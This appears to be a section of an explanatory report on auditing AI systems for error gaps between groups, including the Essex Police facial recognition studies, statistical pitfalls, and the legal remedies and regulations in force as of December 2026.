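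According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), both studies found that the software was best at recognising Black men on the watchlist. The Cambridge researchers found the gap statistically significant, but the laboratory did not. At the police threshold of 55, the laboratory's detection rate was 94.3% for Black men and 86.5% for white men, and a test of all six combinations of sex and ethnicity gave a p-value of 0.15.

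These results conflict less than they seem to, because a test of six groups at once can miss a gap between two of them. Comparing only Black and white men, using the laboratory's published averages and standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002. Picking out the most extreme of the 15 possible pairs would be misleading without a correction, but 0.002 is just below the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033.

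The software may still not be the cause. Detection rates varied from 84% to 93% between filming days, and more Black volunteers attended on the day with the highest rate than on any other. Comparing Black and white men filmed on the same day would help to separate the effect of the software from that of the filming day.

The laboratory's false alerts show why an auditor should count people rather than events. At a threshold of 55, with 180,000 photos on the watchlist, three people set off seven false alerts. The published averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half her walks. Black women made about 15% of the walks. If the walks were independent, Black women would set off five or more of the seven alerts by chance in only about one in 800 audits, so a careless auditor would report strong evidence of a gap. The laboratory avoided this mistake by first calculating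 a rate for each person, which gave a p-value of 0.47.

That result leaves open whether the false alert rates differ. When the laboratory lowered the threshold to 40, there were many more false alerts, and the rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women (p < 0.001). The few alerts at 55 point in the same direction. The laboratory classed the software as equitable at 55 because the differences were not significant, but three people are far too few to establish that the rates are equal. The evidence that false alerts are rare at that setting is much better. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects about one for every 5,700 passers-by.

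The laboratory also did not correct for multiple testing. At a threshold of 40, it ran eight tests, four on detection and four on false alerts. After a Bonferroni correction, a difference in detection by ethnicity (p = 0.043) would no longer be statistically significant, but all four results on false alerts still would be.

Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. The Cambridge researchers thought this unlikely to be due to chance alone. The probability of four or more by chance is about 4%, which is suggestive but, with only six people, not strong evidence. Essex Police maintains that neither of the two studies found evidence of disproportionate false identifications.

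The two studies' results also differed on overall accuracy. At the same threshold, the software recognised 50.7% of people on the watchlist in the Cambridge study and 89% in the laboratory's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Different conditions may be one reason, since the laboratory's volunteers walked past on bright days and had been told not to look down at their phones. The county's Data Ethics Committee (2025) advised the police to bring the two teams together to find an explanation, and to test the software regularly.

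### When outcomes or group labels are missing

An auditor often sees outcomes only for people the system treated a certain way. A lender, for example, can count wrongful approvals but not wrongful refusals. It could estimate the wrongful refusals by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If 30% of them repay, about 30% of all refused applicants probably would have repaid too.

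Courts can't release dangerous defendants at random. But where courts assign cases to judges randomly, researchers can learn something from defendants whom lenient judges released and stricter judges would have detained.

Police records of live facial recognition are similarly incomplete. Essex Police reports that at one deployment, the cameras scanned 32,976 faces and produced 15 alerts, all correct. Nobody knows how many of the 2,275 people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. In both studies, the researchers avoided this problem by using volunteers whose identities they knew.

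Data on group membership may also be missing. US researchers often estimate race from a person's surname and neighbourhood, which gives a probability for each group. An auditor can then count a patient with a 70% probability of belonging to group B as 0.7 of a member. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the resulting miss rate is wrong if the probabilities are on average too high or too low among the patients the system missed or among those it detected.

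Suppose a system misses 120 of 1,000 ill patients. Adding up each patient's probability of being in group B gives an estimated 294 group B patients, 44 of them missed, for a miss rate of 15%. If those probabilities are 5 percentage points too low on average among the 120 missed patients, but right on average among the others, the estimate leaves out six missed patients from group B. The true rate is then 50 in 300, or 16.7%. The auditor can't know the size of the error unless patients report their own group, so Wastvedt and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for a range of plausible errors and reporting the highest and lowest results.

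*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of how AI triage tools perform in real clinics, found four suitable studies. Two had collected enough information to compare accuracy or safety between social groups, but none of the four did so.

### Groups too small to judge

Combining characteristics such as sex, race and age quickly produces very small groups. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that a fixed limit on the acceptable gap treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They calculate how many rejections it takes to show that a small group is at a disadvantage. For a group of ten, it takes at least six if the system rejects 30% of people overall, and at least nine if it rejects half. If the system rejects 90%, a group needs at least 35 members for any result to be significant.

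*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a test run on simulated data with a planted gap of 0.15. The test found the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group that is too small to test as unresolved, rather than cleared. The auditor can then collect more data, combine similar groups, or consider other evidence, such as which features the model uses and how staff apply its results.

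*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (2026) tests AI tools that sort messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It follows a similar rule, reporting results for every group but marking those with fewer than 30 truly hazardous cases as too small for reliable conclusions. It also gives each group a Wilson interval, a type of confidence interval that works fairly well for small samples. If a system misses 2 of 10 cases, for instance, the interval for its miss rate runs from about 6% to 51%.

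### Systems that change after the audit

An audit covers one version of a system. After the two studies in Essex, Corsight adjusted its software to reduce the gap in detection, so the published results may not apply to the version now in use. An audit of different software is even weaker evidence. According to Biometric Update, the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that Essex Police had earlier justified its threshold with a test of another company's algorithm.

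Essex Police started using the system again in April 2026. It has since scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to a company announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By a standard rule of thumb, the underlying false-match rate is probably below about 1 in 118,000. But the absence of false matches doesn't show whether the gap in detection has closed, because the police still can't count the people the system misses.

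To spot changes between audits, an organisation can keep a running total of how far each month's gap exceeds the usual gap plus a tolerance. If the usual gap is 3 points and the tolerance is 1 point, a month with a 6-point gap adds 2 to the total, and four such months in a row bring it from zero to 8. A month with a gap below 4 points reduces the total, though never below zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes a set limit, so a small but lasting change can trigger it even if no single month looks unusual.

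Choosing the limit is hard. When Roy and colleagues simulated this kind of monitoring for 16 diseases, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random sample of patients they used than on the disease. A limit that works well at one hospital may therefore work badly at another.

### Working without access to the model

Head and Metaxa's *AI Auditing* describes several kinds of audit that outsiders can do without seeing a system's code. Auditors can collect the system's public results automatically, set up fake user accounts, or recruit real users to test it. In each case, the auditor controls or observes what goes in, records what comes out, and draws conclusions about the system from the difference between the two.

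ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer consumers' health questions, is a recent example. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the system on 60 patient descriptions written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. In 52% of emergencies, the system recommended care that was not urgent enough. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation rose nearly twelvefold, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

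The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but their confidence intervals didn't rule out differences large enough to matter to patients. They collected one response for each combination, 960 in total, so they couldn't measure how often the system would answer the same question differently. An outsider could measure this by sending each description many times.

Like the invented mortgage applications described earlier, these cases isolate the effect of a detail such as race. They can also reveal errors if experts agree on the right answer. They cannot show how often real patients get wrong results, because real patients may describe their symptoms differently. An outsider also cannot retrain the model to find out whether a gap is an accident of training.

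Access alone doesn't guarantee a good audit. New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools to be public, but according to Head and Metaxa, employers have published very few. Many of those lack important demographic data or use test data instead of records of real applicants. By contrast, outside researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software worked worse for women with darker skin. The companies they contacted improved their products, but the others did not.

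## Who answers for a repeated error

An auditor may need hundreds of cases from each group to find a gap in error rates, but a person affected by the gap sees only their own case. A woman refused a loan can find out that the lender has her income wrong, but not that it refuses reliable women twice as often as reliable men. Remedies that depend on individuals coming forward therefore work much better for isolated mistakes than for patterns of error.

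### Matching the remedy to the error

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses to harm from AI into four kinds. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention acts before it occurs.

Appeals work well for random errors, because a second review will usually be right, but they do much less about repeated errors. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 1,500 of 10,000 reliable applicants from one group each year, and 500 of 10,000 from another. If a tenth of those refused appeal and reviewers overturn 60% of the refusals they see, appeals correct 90 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. That leaves 1,410 and 470, still a ratio of three to one, and the model makes the same errors again the next year. Improving the model to lower the first group's error rate to 5% would prevent 1,000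 wrongful refusals a year, most of them affecting people who would never have appealed.

Some people can't appeal. A patient whom a scan-reading system wrongly labels healthy has no reason to complain until symptoms appear.

One person's claim can sometimes fix a problem that affects many people. Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit, for example, limits when the city's police can arrest anyone based on a face match.

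### How a disparate impact claim works

Disparate impact is the legal theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, without any intent to discriminate. The US Supreme Court accepted it for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. Credit regulations borrowed it in 1977, and NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by a consumer law group that opposes the recent changes, sets out the old wording. A claim has three steps:

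1. The borrowers show that a particular practice falls more heavily on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The borrowers can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need about as well with less unequal effects.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and the lender proves that its scores predict default. The borrowers then produce an equally accurate model that approves 60% of white applicants and 52% of Black applicants. If the lender could reasonably have used that model, the borrowers should win. Equally accurate models often have different gaps in approval rates between groups, so the third step, proving that a less discriminatory alternative was available, may be easier against software than against a loan officer.

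These claims also suit large groups. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software, then sued Workday itself. In 2024 a federal court in California let his claims about unequal effects go ahead but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In 2025 it allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. None of them could have shown a pattern from their own rejections alone.

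But such a claim usually starts from a gap in selections, which is not the same as a gap in errors. In the earlier credit example, the approval rates for thin and thick files have an impact ratio of 0.88. That would pass the four-fifths rule used in employment, even though the lender refused reliable applicants far more often if their files were thin.

A law that bans only intentional discrimination covers far fewer errors. In a 1979 case about jobs for veterans, the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A lender that picks postcodes in order to keep out Black applicants meets that definition. The developer that trained its health algorithm on costs probably doesn't, and neither does a lender whose applicants have thin credit files or a company whose network learned too little about some faces. Even a company that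 discovers a gap and leaves it in place doesn't necessarily intend to discriminate, though its knowledge may count as evidence of intent.

### The 2026 credit rule

US credit law moved in this direction in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lending discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements it. On 22 April the bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The regulation now states that the Act does not recognise such liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Using neutral criteria is still unlawful, but only if a lender intentionally uses them as stand-ins for race or another protected characteristic.

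The bureau bases its reasoning on the wording of the laws. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains that the Supreme Court accepted effects claims under the housing and age discrimination laws because both contain phrases about results, such as "otherwise adversely affect". The credit law only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, which the bureau reads as referring to the lender's motive.

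NCLC replies that *Griggs* allowed effects claims under similar language, that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit law, and that Congress later amended the law several times without objecting to the effects test. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to its proposal, but adopted it largely unchanged. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (Kaplinsky, 2026) defends the final rule as a disciplined return to the statute. The bureau has the stronger argument about the statute's text, although its opponents have the better case on the history.

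Courts make the final decision on what a law means, and they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of it. Husch Blackwell notes that one federal appeals court has assumed that the credit law allows effects claims, another has expressly left the question open, and none has definitively ruled them out. Borrowers can therefore still bring these claims and ask a judge to reject the bureau's view.

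Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and that written arguments run until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority, it says, "may well rule" for the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second suit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The rule remains in force as of December 2026.

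The remaining protection depends on the type of loan. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on unequal effects for mortgages and home equity loans, although the housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on such claims. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers must rely on state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may still be unlawful there.

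The rule also leaves in place the notices that explain to refused applicants why a lender turned them down. An applicant can use a notice to find a wrong income figure in their own file, but can't use it to detect a pattern across thousands of files.

### Recalls

Safety law deals with repeated faults more directly. A US carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify the road safety regulator and offer a free remedy for every affected vehicle, including those that have never malfunctioned. Nobody has to prove intent or carelessness, or wait for an injury. Waymo's recall over school buses followed this process.

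The regulator can demand a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk. If a car's detector missed five times as many children as adults, the regulator could demand a recall because of the danger to children, but not because of the gap alone.

The FDA can approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that the developer can retrain a model without a new application each time. Device makers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the agency, but each report describes a single event. If a system that reads scans misses a tumour and another clinic finds it two years later, perhaps nobody will recognise the miss as a malfunction. Even a complete set of reports wouldn't give a miss rate for each group, because the reports would leave out patients the system diagnosed correctly.

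Some harmful software isn't legally a medical device. A 2016 US law excludes administrative tools that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did almost exactly that, so the FDA probably couldn't have recalled it.

### A duty to check

British public bodies have to look for unequal effects before anyone complains. The Equality Act 2010 requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers how they make decisions and does not require a particular result.

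Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court after the force scanned his face in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached the public sector equality duty because it had never tried to establish, directly or through independent checks, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court did not find that it was.

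The force offered two defences that often come up with AI. It first said that the manufacturer would not reveal its training data, for commercial reasons. The court found the secrecy understandable but held that it did not relieve the police of their own duty. The force also said that an officer checked every match. The court replied that this did not fulfil the duty either, and that people also misidentify faces.

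The ruling places the duty to check for disparities on the public body, which is able to test the software. This is an advantage over a claim that a victim has to bring. But a public body that tests its software, finds a disparity and considers it properly may be able to keep using the software. The duty also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the findings quickly. British police used the national database's face search for years before the public learned of its unequal false match rates.

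### AI laws in December 2026

Legislators have also written rules for automated decisions in particular. The table gives the main requirements on bias and error.

| Law | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Check training data for bias, declare accuracy, allow human oversight, correct or recall faulty systems | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
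| New York City hiring law | Yearly independent audit of selection rates by sex and race, with published results | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, an explanation of bad outcomes, correction of data, human review | Takes effect 1 January 2027, but a court order may delay enforcement |

The EU's high-risk duties cover uses such as analysing CVs and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Where appropriate, developers must also tell their customers how well a system performs for specific groups, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments in force since July postponed them to the dates in the table, which come from Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.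 This matters because companies can't easily measure a gap between ethnic groups without data on people's ethnicity.

New York City's audits must report impact ratios, including for combinations such as Black women, but the law sets no pass mark and doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks the right people. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

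Colorado has weakened its rules the most. Its 2024 act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination through risk management programmes and impact assessments. The state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026)) and relies on notices and individual rights. A rejected applicant can correct wrong data, but Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes "opinions, predictions, scores" from correction. An applicant whose data are correct but who was rejected because of a model error can only request a human review, where commercially reasonable.

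Even these rights may start late. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier act, and the court barred the attorney general from enforcing that act or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Enforcement was still suspended in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

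### Developer, deployer and reviewer

Several organisations usually contribute to an AI system, and each can blame another for its errors. Hopkins and colleagues call these networks of organisations AI supply chains, and argue that they lack the features that let ordinary manufacturers isolate and replace a faulty part.

It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can see and fix the error. A developer with many clients can compare results across them and retrain the model. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls the threshold, the cameras or scanners, and who the system is applied to. When Google's mammography system flagged too many women at 12 London sites, the error showed up only in local use. A developer can't fully answer for the choices of British police, who set the parameters of their face searches and, according to Wilding and Boffey, pressed to keep a system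 they knew was biased.

Under Colorado's new law, courts hearing a discrimination case under existing state law must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to. Contract terms that shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other are generally void, so a large software company usually can't make its customers pay for its share. Developers must also disclose known limitations, but a company that never tests its system for gaps won't have any to disclose.

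The human reviewer is the third line of defence. Colorado requires reviewers to have training, access to the evidence and the power to override the system, and says they must not "default to the system output".

Evidence suggests that people who meet these conditions still miss patterned errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with an AI model's diagnoses. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

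| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI, with images explaining its reasoning | 63.9% |

The clinicians did worse with the biased models than with no AI, and the explanations made no statistically significant difference. The clinicians were judging written cases rather than real patients, but results from real use are consistent with this. Doctors who saw the health-cost scores corrected little of the racial gap, and police inspectors found that officers relied too heavily on face matches.

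Part of the problem is that each reviewer sees too few cases. Suppose a doctor handles 40 ill patients from each of two groups in a year, and the system misses four in one group and eight in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one year in five, and the doctor may not learn of most of the misses until later. A hospital that pools the results of 50 doctors can find the gap easily. Reviewers can catch an odd result in a single case, but the organisation has to count the errors across cases.

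### The case against heavier duties

Businesses object first to the cost. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what complying with its draft rules will cost and will finish them only shortly before they apply. It asks for at least 12 months. In Europe, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay merely postpones the problem. Large companies can spread such costs over many customers more easily than small ones can.

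The Chamber also warns that badly designed duties can discourage human review. Colorado's draft presumes that a tool influenced a decision if the reviewer saw its output and the decision matched it. A careful reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently would trigger the presumption, though the company could rebut it. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, create the opposite incentive. They apply only when a system decides without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), so a company can avoid them by adding a qualified reviewer. This exemption is generous given how poorly reviewers performed in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

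A more serious worry is that strict duties could keep people from using safer systems. Suppose doctors miss 15% of tumours in each of two groups, and a new scan reader misses 8% in one and 12% in the other. With 1,000 ill patients in each group, the doctors miss 300 tumours and the system misses 200. If the law banned any gap in error rates between groups, 100 more tumours would be missed, 30 of them in the group that the system serves less well. This is a good argument against requiring equal error rates, but none of the laws described here requires them. Disparate impact law allows a useful practice unless a fairer one works about as well, and a recall normally leads to a repair, not a ban.

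Human decision-makers also make systematic errors, and nobody requires a yearly audit of each recruiter or loan officer. If only software faces scrutiny, an employer may return to human judgement that is no fairer and is harder to check. But one model can repeat the same error at hundreds of employers, and testing it once can protect all their applicants. That justifies some extra duties for widely shared systems, but far fewer for a small firm's own tool.

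Liability can also discourage companies from looking for gaps, since a company that measures one creates evidence against itself. US credit law protects some of the tests that lenders run on themselves, if they correct what they find. The protection covers tests such as sending in pretend applicants, but not statistical analysis of a lender's own loan files, which is how a lender would find most of the gaps in its model.
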